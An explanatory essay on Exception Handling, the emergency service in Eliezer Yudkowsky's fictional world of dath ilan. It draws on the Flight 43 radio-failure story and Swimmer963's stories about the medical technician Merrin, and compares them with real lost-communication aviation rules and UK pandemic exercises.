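# Exception Handling, the emergency service in Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional world of dath ilan

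## What dath ilan is and where Exception Handling appears

Exception Handling is the emergency service of dath ilan, a fictional parallel Earth whose people coordinate far better than we do. When an event falls outside ordinary procedure, such as an airliner losing every radio link at once or a patient arriving whom no standard treatment fits, someone declares an exception and Exception Handling takes charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has argued for some twenty years that advanced AI could kill everyone, invented dath ilan.

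People who worry about AI discuss dath ilan, a parallel Earth, mostly because Yudkowsky created it. An AI catastrophe would be an emergency without precedent, and dath ilan is his most detailed picture of a society that prepares for such emergencies. When someone on Facebook asked him to name dath ilan's biggest problem, he guessed that its leaders were worrying about artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can think about anything a person can. Thomas Kwa's *how dath ilan coordinates around solving ai alignment* combines that answer with passages from the stories, for readers curious how a competent civilization would try to make AI safe.

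### From an April Fools' joke to a shared fiction

Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan, which he writes in lower case, on 1 April 2014 in a Tumblr post called *My April Fools Day Confession*. In it he claimed to be an average man from another world who had woken up in Eliezer Yudkowsky's body. He said none of "his" ideas were original, because everyone in his world learned them at school. The narrator decides that if his arrival has any purpose, it is to deal with Earth's "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI starts to improve itself faster than people can follow.

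Yudkowsky returned to the joke on 1 April 2021, answering questions on Facebook as a visitor from a parallel Earth with much higher coordination. Ben Pace copied the exchange to LessWrong, the discussion forum that formed around Yudkowsky's essays. Some readers there were frustrated that too many answers amounted to "we are good at economics, so that doesn't happen", without explaining how any of it worked. The fiction partly answers that complaint, because an author who writes about an aircraft in trouble has to decide who calls whom, and in what order.

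Most of the fiction is glowfic, role-play stories that two or more authors write as a forum thread, each posting the words and thoughts of their own characters. Glowfic had become Yudkowsky's main output by the time Kwa wrote *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences*. He posts as Iarwain. In the usual plot, someone from dath ilan ends up in a worse-run world. In *a dath ilani matchmaker in King Randale's court*, that person is Thellim, who matches readers with novels for a living. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilani sandboxes* lists Alicorn as Yudkowsky's co-author on that thread, but another page of the wiki lists Swimmer963. Alicorn co-wrote *but hurting people is wrong* with Yudkowsky.

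The longest of these stories is planecrash, also called Project Lawful, which passed a million words in 2022. Its hero, Keltham, dies in a plane crash and wakes in Golarion, in a country ruled by Hell. Yudkowsky wrote most of it with lintamande, although a commenter on *Rational actors don't respond to threats* counted five authors on one of the later threads.

Yudkowsky later rebuilt dath ilan on the premise that "the median person is Eliezer Yudkowsky", according to *Dath Ilan*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers. In the entry's example, an average dath ilani brought to Earth as a child would read about causal decision theory, a standard academic account of rational choice, and go on to invent timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's own rival to it. In 2014 he had joked that he was ordinary where he came from. In the revision he takes the joke literally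 and works out what a planet of such people would build.

The other large change is the history screen, which is absent from the 2014 post. In the later version, Civilization has hidden its past from nearly everyone alive, locking away the old books and mothballing the old cities, for reasons it keeps secret. As a result, Keltham and Thellim arrive in other worlds with little idea of what a less coordinated society looks like, and have to learn from experience. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan* warns that details from the early threads may no longer hold, so the later account is the safer guide where two conflict.

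### Civilization and its dead

About a billion people live on dath ilan, in a single global society called Civilization. It has one world government, Governance, above many cities that run their own affairs in different ways. Its technology is roughly level with ours, or slightly behind.

The encyclopedia entry puts dath ilan's average IQ at 143 in Earth terms, the result of an unknown number of generations in which the state paid for what it calls "heritage optimization". On Earth about one person in five hundred scores that high. When a steward or a junior pilot in these stories reasons calmly about probabilities while the cabin lights flash, it is hard to tell how much of the composure comes from good procedure and how much from the author's choice to give the population such high intelligence.

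Two of Civilization's institutions appear wherever Exception Handling does. The Keepers are an order whose members train in rationality far more rigorously than anyone else. They look after knowledge that could harm the people who learn it, and they act as a counterweight to Governance. The encyclopedia's example is dath ilan's equivalent of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. She talked to the Keepers before taking her idea for nuclear weapons to Governance.

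Prediction markets are the second. People bet on whether something will happen, and the price serves as a probability. If a ticket that pays 100 when a machine arrives on time trades at 30, the bettors together give the machine a 30 percent chance of arriving on time. Several such bets together give a whole forecast. In one of the hospital scenes, market prices imply a 20 percent chance that a piece of equipment will be ready within three and a half hours, a 50 percent chance within four and a half and an 80 percent chance within five, and the staff plan their shifts around those numbers. Most officials on Earth would have to call an expert for the same information, and the two might understand an answer like "probably by this evening" differently.

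Dath ilan freezes everyone who dies, and chimpanzees too, expecting that a later age will be able to revive them. People therefore regard a death in a hospital bed as a long wait, and a character in Yudkowsky's *aviation is the most dangerous routine activity*, the story of an airliner that loses contact with the ground, speaks naturally of people dying "temporarily". In these stories, "true death" means the destruction of the brain, which no later age could undo.

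In a passage of planecrash that Kwa quotes, Keltham says that about a hundred people a year die for real. At Earth's present death rate, a population of a billion would have around eight million deaths a year, so roughly one death in eighty thousand is permanent. Keltham also says that the market's estimate of the chance that the frozen will come back is 97 percent. He stresses that this is the probability of the whole outcome, including Civilization surviving and keeping the bodies safe for long enough, and that the Keepers are free to bet against it if they know better.

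Given those two numbers, a dath ilani emergency planner will rank a fire, a drowning in deep water or a high-speed crash as much worse than a heart attack in a city, where the freezing team can usually reach the patient. This ranking explains the title of the aviation story. An airliner is not especially likely to fail, but when one does, the passengers' brains may end up, in the narrator's words, "smashed, roasted, or sinking to the bottom of the sea". The flight in that story carries 175 passengers, and losing them all would nearly triple the year's true deaths.

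Civilization applies this reasoning even to murder. The Alignment Forum's entry describes a government service, the Surreptitious Head Removers, for murderers who do not want their victims to die permanently. The removers collect the head for freezing and swear not to report the killer. A court trying the case may not consider whether the head is missing, so a murderer has nothing to lose by calling them. The service is a grotesque joke, but it is also typical of institutions in these stories, which identify the loss nobody can reverse and then remove every incentive that would make it more likely.

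### What "exception" means

The name comes from programming. A program normally runs its instructions in order, but eventually it reaches something that an instruction cannot process. *Exception Handling*, a page from the manual for the programming language Nim, gives the example of a program that reads the first two lines of a file, which should hold numbers, and adds them. If the second line is the word "seven", the routine that converts text into numbers cannot process it.

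A badly designed routine might treat the word as zero and continue, and the wrong total would turn up in someone's accounts weeks later. Nim's routine stops and raises an exception, a signal that identifies the kind of failure. The program skips the remaining steps and jumps to the block of code that the programmer wrote for that kind of failure. The example has one block for a sum too large to store, another for text that is not a number or a file that cannot be read, and a third for other errors. A final block closes the file whether or not there was an error. If no block fits, the signal passes to the part of the program that called this one, then to the part that called that, and so on. If no part handles it, the program crashes.

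*Exceptions*, a tutorial chapter for the D programming language, starts from the premise that unexpected situations are a normal part of any program. Exceptions let the program recover from them if possible and stop it otherwise.

Dath ilan applies the same idea to people. A worker who meets a case outside the rules says "Exception!" aloud, rather than quietly bending the rules or following them to a disastrous result. Everyone then knows that a different set of rules applies. In the aviation story, the captain is close to the end of her permitted shift with the plane still in the air, and she takes some satisfaction in knowing that she can declare an exception and keep flying. A more zealous regulator might have fitted controls that locked her out. Declaring exceptions lets Civilization keep a strict rule about working hours without having to foresee every case in which the rule would be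 stupid.

An exception handler can itself fail, and the same story has a joke about this. When a program on dath ilan crashes because its exception handler hit an error that nobody had provided for, the crash report includes a standard message that the employer should fire the programmer. Ordinary code has a handler to catch its errors, but the handler usually has no backup, so it has to be simpler and sturdier than whatever it rescues. The joke appears in a description of an emergency radio simple enough for a competent person to build from scrap.

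### Which stories show the institution, and how far to trust them

The typical glowfic hero leaves dath ilan on the first page, so Exception Handling usually doesn't appear. Glowfic Wiki still describes *but hurting people is wrong* as the only thread set even partly on the planet, a note that must predate the stories most relevant here. Planecrash also contains little about the service, though it is a rich source on how dath ilani think. Even the passages Kwa collected on how Civilization faces its gravest danger describe the actions of the Keepers, nine Legislators and 324 Representatives, and never mention Exception Handling.

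The best evidence comes from shorter pieces, though some carry more weight than others. Yudkowsky decides what is canon, or officially true of the setting, and has declared one thread, *once you have reached the summit of your own heart*, non-canonical. By that standard, his aviation story ranks first. He wrote it alone, it takes place entirely on dath ilan, and it shows Exception Handling's ground staff at work and talking to the people they are trying to help. The story is a reply to Lintamande's *aviation is really remarkably safe*, and in his opening note Yudkowsky presents it as an alternative take and asks readers to start with hers.

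Yudkowsky also wrote stories with Swimmer963, whose character Merrin is a medical technician. The important one is *for no laid course prepare*, subtitled *how Merrin came to the attention of Exception Handling*, which follows a single hospital emergency hour by hour. According to Glowfic Wiki's planecrash page, the pair also wrote *a dath ilani EMT in queen abrogail's court*, but that story sends Merrin to the same hellish country as Keltham, so it too takes place away from the service.

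Swimmer963 continued alone with *to face the death you're never that far from*, in which Merrin already works for Exception Handling and pulls a drowned man out of the sea. The story then follows his intensive care for ten days. Glowfic Wiki lists it under the warning "dubiously canonical dath ilan". Swimmer963 invented Merrin and is a good authority on how she works and what wears her out. She is also well informed about how Civilization organizes or pays for the service, but has less authority there.

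The last kind of source is fan fiction by complete outsiders, which should not be taken as information about dath ilan. In Ozy Brennan's *dark ilan*, the Chief of Exception Handling has a cat that turns out to run a separate Exception Handling for cats. The story's hero also brings a Keeper a number of oddities, including that Civilization spends a great deal on preparing for emergencies that have never happened. That one might also bother a sceptical reader of the canonical stories.

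## How an emergency is handled: the case of Flight 43

In *aviation is the most dangerous routine activity*, Flight 43 is a scheduled ocean crossing, and nobody on board finds out what has gone wrong until the plane lands. This makes the case a good test of procedure, because the crew can't look up the answer and must depend on what other people prepared before takeoff and on their own habits for thinking while confused.

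### What Civilization prepares before takeoff

Dath ilan lets people take most risks that endanger only themselves. Anyone can buy heroin, but nobody can simply buy an aircraft and fly it, because a falling plane kills people who never agreed to the risk. The legal basis for this restriction is that the whole population jointly rents the planet's airspace from Governance for a small yearly sum per person, since nearly everyone would pay to keep uninsured aircraft away from their house. A faction that wanted looser rules could in principle outbid the rest of the population, but none has. Inventors with untested machines go to a region called Crashland.

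The insurers would owe an enormous amount if a plane hit a skyscraper, so they have made sure that every aircraft carries a tamper-proof transponder, which reports the plane's position to satellites. A plane whose transponder fails has to stay away from cities and nuclear plants, which probably have missiles. The people in charge of those missiles are "Law-Abiding Sociopaths", who would shoot down a full airliner if they calculated that it was the better choice.

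A plane that loses contact therefore needs a way to show it is harmless without talking to anyone. Before each flight, air traffic control prints a backup route that avoids everything worth defending and ends at an emergency landing field. If the plane loses contact, it turns onto this route at an exact clock time, which depends only on the rough period in which the trouble began. For example, the instructions might be to turn at 15:00 after any failure between 14:00 and 14:30. A pilot who noticed the failure at 14:10 and a controller who noticed it at 14:25 would then both know where the plane would be at 15:05.

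The crew also have a shortwave radio. Shortwave signals bounce between the upper atmosphere and the ground, sometimes for thousands of kilometres, and need no satellite. A solar flare can drown them out, so shortwave is less reliable than a satellite link, but the radio has much less in it that can break. It transmits the voice without digital encoding. Expensive models have a chip that tests the circuits, but the designers ensure the chip can't stop the radio from working, and a user who distrusts the chip can pull it out. Civilization keeps the emergency bands empty except for regular ticks, broadcast around the planet, whose spacing identifies the frequency. A working radio should always pick up the ticks, so a user who hears none knows that something is wrong.

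Earth's airliners carry the same kind of radio but use it differently. The *North Atlantic Operations and Airspace Manual* (2026) requires aircraft flying beyond VHF range to have two long-range systems, one of which must be HF, the aviation name for shortwave. Crews use HF for everyday messages, on 24 shared frequencies, through radio operators who relay them to controllers. Because the radio is used daily, somebody soon notices if it breaks. Dath ilan gets part of that benefit from the ticks and the self-tests, and a crew in trouble there doesn't have to compete with other crews' position reports.

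### Two pilots, one bet and a steward

Several red lights come on in the cockpit at once. The captain calls an exception and reports that the plane has lost satellite positioning, the transponder and the Network, dath ilan's internet. The three systems use widely separated frequencies, and their equipment is spread between the nose and the tail. There is no storm nearby, and nobody has forecast a solar flare. The first officer checks that an emergency beacon has switched on automatically. Then, in case something else fails, he lights a sign for passengers to return to their seats without hurrying.

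He then asks the captain what they should do next, using a set phrase that requires each of them to form an opinion before hearing the other's. If the captain announced her plan first, he might agree out of deference. They argue only after this step. He points out that whatever disabled the other equipment might also damage the shortwave set if they turn it on now. She replies that people on the ground may have urgent instructions for them, and that they have a spare set.

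With his hand at the switch, he gives odds of 2:1 that the emergency band is clear, which is a probability of two thirds. She is at 1:1, or one half, and proposes a bet. If the radio works she pays him 40, and if it fails he pays her 60. By their own estimates, they expect to gain:

- Officer: (2/3 × 40) − (1/3 × 60) ≈ 6.7
- Captain: (1/2 × 60) − (1/2 × 40) = 10

Both can expect a profit, which no terms could have offered them if they had agreed on the probability. Risking 60 to win 40 breaks even at a probability of 60 percent, which lies between her 50 and his 67. Their expected profits add up to about 16.7, the one-sixth gap between their probabilities multiplied by the 100 at stake.

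The radio's diagnostic light comes on green, but there are no ticks. The captain has won the bet, although a pedant could dispute this because the fault was in the plane's equipment and the band was presumably clear. According to the narrator, the money hardly matters to them, and they want to know which of them understands the emergency better. They can't learn much about that from a single bet. He had given silence a chance of one third and she had given it one half, so the result favours her judgment by 3 to 2. Someone who had thought them equally likely to understand the emergency better should now put 60 percent on her. The bet is more useful for revealing their disagreement. If both had said "it should work", neither would have noticed that one of them was much less confident.

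Two pilots can still make the same mistake, so the captain calls in a steward. She looks him over through the peepholes of the cockpit airlock, in case someone's plan depends on her opening the door. She tells him only what they saw and did, not what they inferred. He can't think of an ordinary explanation either. He also asks the pilots to point to the lights they see as red, which checks their eyesight as well as their reasoning.

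### The passengers and their market

The captain then tells the passengers nearly everything. She lists the dead frequencies, says that standard protocol doesn't cover the situation, and announces that the plane will turn in 27 minutes. She calls this a default plan that anyone may improve on. A passenger who thinks they have a critical insight can stake 100 hours' worth of unskilled labour, dath ilan's unit of money, against a bounty of at least 10,000. The stake discourages people from passing on every stray thought, but it is worth risking on an idea with more than about a one percent chance of earning the bounty.

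One of the stewards has training in running a prediction market without the Network. Ten minutes into the emergency, bettors put 25 percent on a criminal having sabotaged the plane's radios, 5 percent on other explanations that anyone can name, and 70 percent on everything else. The captain is surprised, since the aviation proverb is that it's never supercriminals. But 25 percent is enough for the crew to act on, because a saboteur who reached the radios could have reached the navigation computer too. They start buying up every compass on board, borrow five wristwatches chosen at random to check the computer's clock, and work out the plane's position from the angle of the Sun. This is probably the best use of the market in the story, because the checks are easy and worth making even though the chance of sabotage is only 25 percent.

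After fifteen minutes the crew unpack the portable backup radio. It can exchange signals with the cockpit radio, but neither picks up anything from the ground. Bettors raise the chance of a criminal conspiracy to 70 percent. They reason that a disaster big enough to silence every emergency transmitter in Civilization should have silenced the plane's as well, whereas somebody who had tampered with both radios could produce this result.

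The figure later reaches 73 percent, and a passenger who is good with electronics wants to drill through the cabin lining and use the plane's metal skin as an aerial. The captain refuses. A determined criminal could jam the new aerial, so they would probably learn only whether a criminal exists by drilling, and she doesn't think that is worth any risk to the cabin.

Yudkowsky acknowledges the market's faults. One steward has bought a 1000-to-1 ticket that pays out if the plane has slipped into another world, a stock plot in dath ilani fiction. He explains that he would need the money more if it were true. His purchase pushes up the price without adding any information. It is also unclear who would pay him, and the captain thinks that nobody can trust prices in a currency that would be worthless if Civilization had vanished. Some passengers are betting that the pilots did it, which creates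 a conflict of interest, so the stewards share those odds with the passengers but not with the pilots.

The plane turns on schedule. The crew expect supersonic aircraft from Exception Handling to meet them about an hour after the failure. They think a delay of another 45 minutes or so could still be explained, but nobody comes.

### Landing against orders

The short-range radio works on the first attempt. A controller at Exception Handling's Station 91 tells the crew that they are expected and may land. The first officer then mentions that they lost all contact. This surprises the controller, who had heard that Flight 43 was in intermittent contact and had no other mechanical trouble. The controller admits to being confused, declares an exception inside the emergency procedure, and orders the plane not to land.

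The captain takes over the radio. She has concluded that somebody is controlling what her crew can perceive, and the voice on the radio might be that person's. She declares an exception and says that she will land if she sees a clear runway. This is the twelfth time in dath ilan's recorded history that anyone has declared an exception to an exception from an exception. The crew's first declaration replaced the normal rules with the emergency procedure, the controller then suspended the emergency procedure, and now the captain has suspended the controller's order. Neither side accepts the other's authority, so they have to negotiate, whereas a program would pass the error up to the part in charge.

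The controller, another Law-Abiding Sociopath, briefly considers blowing up the plane but decides against it. The next proposal is to let the plane land but keep everyone aboard, so that a criminal can't slip away. The captain asks why, then explains that somebody has tampered with the aircraft and she wants her passengers off it. Once they know each other's reasons, they easily reach a compromise in which the passengers will leave at once and wait under lockdown in a room at the back of the station. The captain also asks for green and purple lights on the field, as a weak check that she has been talking to the people who control it.

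The plane lands safely. It helps a great deal that Yudkowsky made the captain and the controller calm, honest and quick to explain themselves. With a prouder captain or a more literal controller, the same powers could have led to a missile launch.

Meanwhile, Exception Handling's headquarters guesses that the plane is connected to another strange event that day. It confines everyone who knows about Flight 43 to one room for ten minutes while officials brief the Chief Executive of Civilization. The people in the room can make outside calls only to the plane or Exception Handling. Civilization then halts trading on every nonessential market on the planet, which it does less than once a decade.

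### How the criminals got past the system

At about the time the plane lost contact, news broke that a team of young physicists had found a superconductor that worked at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Such a material, which carries electricity without loss, would have transformed power generation and space travel, and markets moved enormously. The independent experts who had supposedly verified the discovery were on Flight 43, returning from a conference.

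The experts hadn't verified anything; criminals had taken over their accounts and pocket devices and were sending confirmations in their names. Anyone could check that the experts were on a plane, so nobody found it odd that they weren't giving interviews. The young physicists were also victims. They believed they had hired real verifiers, and a fake lawyer talked them into going public early. Dozens of conspirators could each take a profit small enough to escape notice, and Civilization can't fully reverse the trades.

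The plan required the plane to be silent without anyone on the ground realizing it. A completely silent plane would have brought the supersonic escort, so the criminals tricked Exception Handling into thinking that Flight 43 had an unremarkable, partial radio fault. The service was also busy with the superconductor news, and nobody connected a minor report about a diverted flight with the whereabouts of the people vouching for the discovery.

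A related weakness of the simple radio is that it lacks the encryption that would have let the captain and the controller prove who they were. Its designers left encryption out because it needs complicated chips, and they wanted a radio that would survive accidents. That choice makes sense for a solar flare, but it is a poor defense against an intelligent enemy. The backup route worked better because it needed no working radio and brought the plane to a station that was expecting it.

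The route still had a flaw, because it led straight down through solid cloud onto the runway, and the first officer worried on the way in about what he might meet there. The runway turned out to be clear, but the narrator remarks that after this flight, planners will revise every emergency route to include an explicit option to circle the airfield once before landing. For the false reports that actually defeated the system, Yudkowsky mentions only that airlines will bring in costly new security measures.

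### What real pilots do when the radio fails

Much of this would be familiar to an airline pilot on Earth. A pilot whose radio fails sets the transponder to code 7600, which alerts controllers watching on radar. (This wouldn't have helped Flight 43, whose transponder appeared to be dead.) The pilot then follows US rule 14 CFR 91.185, published online in eCFR's *IFR operations*. In clear weather, the rule requires the pilot to continue by sight and land as soon as practicable.

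In cloud, the pilot flies the last route that a controller assigned. A pilot who was following radar headings goes direct to the point the controller had named. Without an assigned route, the pilot takes the one the controller said to expect or, if there was none, the one in the flight plan. On each stretch, the pilot flies at the highest of the last assigned altitude, the altitude the controller said to expect, and the minimum for that stretch. A pilot who was assigned 5,000 feet and told to expect 7,000 would climb to 8,000 where high ground makes that the minimum. The pilot begins the descent as close as possible to the time the controller gave or, if there was none, to the arrival time calculated from the flight plan.

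As in dath ilan, controllers can work out where the silent plane will go and keep others out of its way. IFATCA's *Communication Failure Policy Review* (2025), a working paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers, dates the basic procedure to 1948. The international version includes a delay much like Flight 43's. Where there is no radar, a pilot in cloud who has missed a compulsory position report normally holds the last assigned speed and level for 20 minutes before adjusting them to the flight plan. IFATCA wants a minimum waiting period in all such procedures, because pilots and controllers may take many minutes to notice that they have lost contact.

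Captains on Earth can also declare exceptions. *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, says it is "virtually impossible" to write rules for every case of radio failure. The pilot decides whether the situation is an emergency, and if it is, regulation 91.3(b) permits departures from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires. Circling is also an established option on Earth. Under the FAA's *Radio Communications Phraseology*, a pilot who arrives without a working radio at an airport with a control tower first stays outside or above its airspace to see which way the traffic is moving. The pilot then joins the circuit and watches the tower for light signals.

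The choice of destination differs in reality, where a pilot in cloud generally has to carry on to the original airport, even if it is hours away and across a border. Some countries send up fighters to meet a silent airliner, and IFATCA reports complaints from the pilots' federation that authorities have tried to recover the cost from airlines and even individual pilots. That gives crews a reason not to admit that the radio has failed, whereas the passengers on Flight 43 long to see an escort. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, is considering whether to let crews turn back soon after departure or divert to an alternate airport named in the flight plan. Each extra option makes the plane's route harder to predict, a problem dath ilan avoids by choosing a single alternate before takeoff.

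The real procedures don't include onboard markets or pilots who bet against each other. Neither 91.185 nor the FAA's guidance gives passengers a role in solving the problem. It isn't obvious that these omissions make flying much less safe. The market on Flight 43 was right about the criminals, but its contribution to safety was a set of checks on the compass, the clock and the Sun, which a suspicious crew could have made without it.

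Dath ilan's planners have a clearer advantage when many aircraft lose contact at once. The first officer takes for granted that the backup routes would keep planes from colliding even if every plane on the planet went silent at the same time. Earth has a partial equivalent over the oceans. The aviation reporter Bill Carey notes in *FAA Offers Guidance For Oceanic Flights During 'ATC Zero'* that air traffic control in New York's oceanic airspace failed in the spring of 2020. A standard notice for such failures, reproduced by OPSGROUP (2021), directs flights already in the area to stay on their last clearance and report their positions by voice, and strongly advises others not to enter.

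The problem is harder near a busy airport. On 28 April 2025, controllers handling arrivals at Newark lost both radar and radio for 90 seconds, according to AIN's *Newark ATC Failures Led to Need for Controller Trauma Leave, FAA Says* (2025). In AOPA's *The problem with lost com procedures*, the airline pilot Chip Wright, who had to divert to Indianapolis during that spring's outages, objects that the US rules assume only one aircraft has a broken radio. He asks what happens if several planes have the same estimated arrival time at the same point, since the rules would bring them all there together. When he wrote, the FAA was working on a procedure with airlines and pilots' unions. Yudkowsky's planners have supposedly solved this for a whole planet, but the story doesn't explain how.

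## How dath ilan rehearses and staffs for rare disasters

The crew of Flight 43 coped because air traffic control had given them a printed route before takeoff, and because they were used to reasoning while confused. Two of Civilization's public holidays are disaster drills, meant to give the general public some practice too.

### The two festivals

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on dath ilan lists two annual festivals, the Alien Invasion Rehearsal Festival and the Oops It's Time To Overthrow the Government Festival. It gives only their names, so readers have to infer their purposes from passages on other topics.

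The best clue to the second is a lesson in planecrash that Keltham remembers from childhood, in which an adult explained why Governance exists. People who own things need police who can outfight any thief. But armed police could turn on the town they protect, so the population as a whole must always be able to outfight the police. People could lose that ability without noticing, and a yearly rehearsal would presumably show them whether they still had it.

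*Through a hole in the sky*, a story by other writers, extends the reasoning to the army. The military employs less than 0.1% of the world's billion people. Civilization could afford more soldiers, but it doesn't want a government that could stay in power without popular support. The narrator adds that even people who "phone in their efforts" on the holiday for practising the overthrow can see that a hostile army would hurt their chances.

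Keltham's lesson lists oversight of the police, freezing teams on constant standby, guards for the frozen, and elections as essentials that Governance buys with the rent from land. It mentions the invasion festival as an example of the extras that Governance can afford because philanthropists give it money. This suggests that Governance organizes the festival. None of these texts puts Exception Handling in charge of the festival or of the rehearsal for overthrowing the government. The service would be an obvious choice to run the invasion drill, but an awkward one to run the overthrow rehearsal if it is part of the government.

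Nobody explains who plays the aliens, how people rehearse a revolution without showing the government their plans, or whether anyone has to fix the faults a rehearsal exposes. An alien invasion is so unlikely that the alien drill is probably most useful as practice for other disasters, when people have to move crowds and pass on messages and no existing plan fits.

*Through a hole in the sky* suggests that the public learns little about handling rare disasters. A gateway opens in the middle of a city and an army from another world rides out. Bettors put the chance of a prank at 70 percent, and curious bystanders stay close enough for the soldiers to prod them with spears. Some of the bystanders have combat certificates, but their courses covered self-defence and safely subduing someone as a group. The usual advice to unarmed people facing an organized, armed force is not to fight it. Emergency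 services do better, making the gateway their top priority within two minutes. Within five, they have passed it to Exception Handling and begun calling in Keepers.

### How Merrin gets the job

Swimmer963's character Merrin is the most fully described of these professionals. In *how Merrin came to the attention of Exception Handling*, she is working at an ordinary hospital on a day she had planned to spend at a convention. The staff must keep a newly arrived patient's body at 20 degrees Celsius while engineers improvise equipment to warm it safely. Merrin gets the case because she is the only staff member with all the required certificates. For hours she adjusts the machines that keep the patient's oxygen and blood pressure within narrow limits, while experts elsewhere decide what to do next.

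Merrin isn't clever by dath ilan's standards. She keeps asking specialists to simplify their graphs, and she snaps at one who tries to teach her the mathematics of a new market system. She asks for the odds of a complication to be explained as if to an eight-year-old. Her advantages are stamina and an enormous amount of practice. She trains on simulations that last two or three hours, and their designers include as many problems as they can. Merrin finds them much harsher than reality, since a real patient isn't trying to catch her out. She has sometimes done eight hours of them after a six-hour shift.

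Partway through the case, the staff connect a machine that oxygenates the patient's blood outside the body. A second-rank Keeper who has been shadowing Merrin could probably have outperformed her on the old equipment by then, but Merrin has twenty times as much emergency practice on the new controls, so she stays in charge. Exception Handling learns by watching her work that she is the right person for this, which an interviewer would have struggled to discover.

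Swimmer963's *to face the death you're never that far from* is set two and a half years later, when Merrin has joined Exception Handling. A relative of her patient looks up her record and finds that she has set up a heart-lung bypass 384 times in simulations and about a dozen times on real people. The procedure takes about twenty minutes, so she has spent about 128 hours rehearsing it. She has done it outdoors in 40-degree heat, in earthquake wreckage, in a flooded hospital, and in a cave with only the equipment she could carry. The relative notes that her dexterity and reflexes are below average and that she has developed ways to compensate. He also thinks most dath ilani would have found the repetition painfully boring, which suggests that few of them have the tolerance for boredom that the job requires.

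Merrin thinks that if she had been unavailable, Exception Handling would have sent somebody almost as good, or perhaps better. She believes the service picked her partly because she needs less time to recover afterwards. If she is right, the service has more capable substitutes than her old hospital had.

### Looking after the responder

During the first emergency, an administrator learns from Merrin's mother what Merrin likes to eat, so that nobody has to distract her by asking, and has a chef make meals she can eat with one hand. Merrin hates the noise of one kind of ventilator, and the planners treat this as a constraint on the treatment. They don't tell her that her shadow is a high-ranking Keeper, because they think the news would shake her confidence.

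Prediction markets cover Merrin too. Bettors estimate how long she can keep going, and are more optimistic than she is. One market covers what would happen if somebody went in and hugged her. The expected benefit is small and the possible harm is large, so nobody does, though Merrin would quite like a hug and somebody to tell her she isn't an idiot.

Exception Handling takes more systematic care of Merrin. In one episode of *Merrin working in Exception Handling*, the personnel department plans twelve-hour day shifts for her, starting between seven and nine, because her records show that she performs best on them. Most of her colleagues in intensive care work six-hour shifts. The department leaves a note telling whoever is on duty to send her to bed at two in the morning, and it recruits four other technicians who can get to know the patient over the next week or two. It also advises a technician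 who admires Merrin's work not to make too much of it. The technician finds this odd but complies.

All this keeps Merrin working, but she still believes that everyone around her is smarter than her. An employee on Earth who learned that her colleagues had instructions on how to talk to her might well resent it. The arrangement depends on a competent and kind personnel department, and it would be easy to abuse.

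### Live odds on a patient

The patient in the second story is Kalorm, whose boat has capsized. Merrin brings him to the surface eleven minutes after he goes under, according to the timeline on Glowfic Wiki. He has refused freezing, so if he dies, it will be a true death. If he lives, he may have brain damage. Bettors trade on both risks throughout his treatment.

The prices first affect a decision in an earlier episode of *Merrin working in Exception Handling*, when Kalorm is in the helicopter. The experts want to treat his dehydration quickly rather than carefully. They estimate that this adds about 3 percent to his risk of dying on the way, but cuts his risk of moderate to severe brain damage by 15 to 25 percent. From their rough idea of what Kalorm would want, they think he would accept the trade. Merrin agrees after hearing the numbers, which take less than thirty seconds to convey.

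The odds of brain damage at three points in the story are:

| Moment | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter, before the decision | 80% | 55% | 35% |
| Helicopter, after it | 72% | 44% | 27% |
| Hospital, after a setback | 70% | 29% | 7% |

The last row adds up to 106 percent, which may be because its categories overlap. In the helicopter update, the first figure is the chance of "at least mild" damage. If the hospital figures work the same way, the 70 percent includes the 29, and the 29 includes the 7. Kalorm would then have a 30 percent chance of no damage, 41 percent of mild damage only, 22 percent of moderate and 7 percent of severe.

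Merrin's hardest task comes soon afterwards, when she has to switch him to the bypass machine without losing his blood pressure. Bettors give her a 60 percent chance. If she fails, they expect the three figures to rise by 12, 9 and 3 points. If she succeeds, they expect falls of 8, 6 and 2. These numbers fit together, as for mild damage:

- Expected rise: 0.4 × 12 = 4.8
- Expected fall: 0.6 × 8 = 4.8

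The other two pairs also cancel out, because if bettors expected the price to be higher on average in ten minutes, they would buy now and push it up. The size of the possible swing is what helps the staff. They can see from the 20-point difference between success and failure that this step deserves their best technician and everyone's full attention, and Merrin succeeds at it.

In Swimmer963's story, the market prices leave out some of what the experts know. Doctors have a secret treatment that protects the brain, and about a third of the experts involved know about it. Because the markets are public, the helicopter odds are based on Kalorm getting the ordinary version of the treatment. Bettors also have only a few hundred past cases to learn from, most of them not very similar to Kalorm's. The narrator calls these markets "ridiculously well-funded", so a patient whose case attracted less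 money might get worse forecasts.

Those past cases exist because of Merrin's first emergency, in which doctors used an experimental sensor to measure damage to brain cells. Secrecy delayed the sensor's release, but most of the planet's hospitals had one within a month of the design becoming public.

### Rehearsals that nobody acted on

Governments on Earth also rehearse for disasters and often learn the right lessons, but they are much slower to act on them. In October 2016, Public Health England, then the national public health agency, ran a three-day exercise called Cygnus. More than 950 participants had to manage an imaginary influenza pandemic in its seventh week, which could infect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. Officials concluded that Britain's plans and resources were insufficient for a severe pandemic. Their report drew 22 detailed lessons,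 several of them about the strain on social care, but the government didn't publish it until October 2020, months after a newspaper obtained it.

The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, reported in *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) that the government had finished work on only eight of the 22 lessons by June 2020. One reason was that it had moved 56 of the 94 staff in its central emergency-planning team to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

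The UK Covid-19 Inquiry went further in its first report (2024), concluding that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had concentrated on influenza, and on coping with the consequences of an outbreak rather than stopping its spread. Cygnus could hardly have corrected this, because its scenario was set in week seven of the outbreak, when it was too late to contain it. Few planners would mistake an alien invasion scenario for a forecast, which is one advantage of rehearsing it. The inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published findings.

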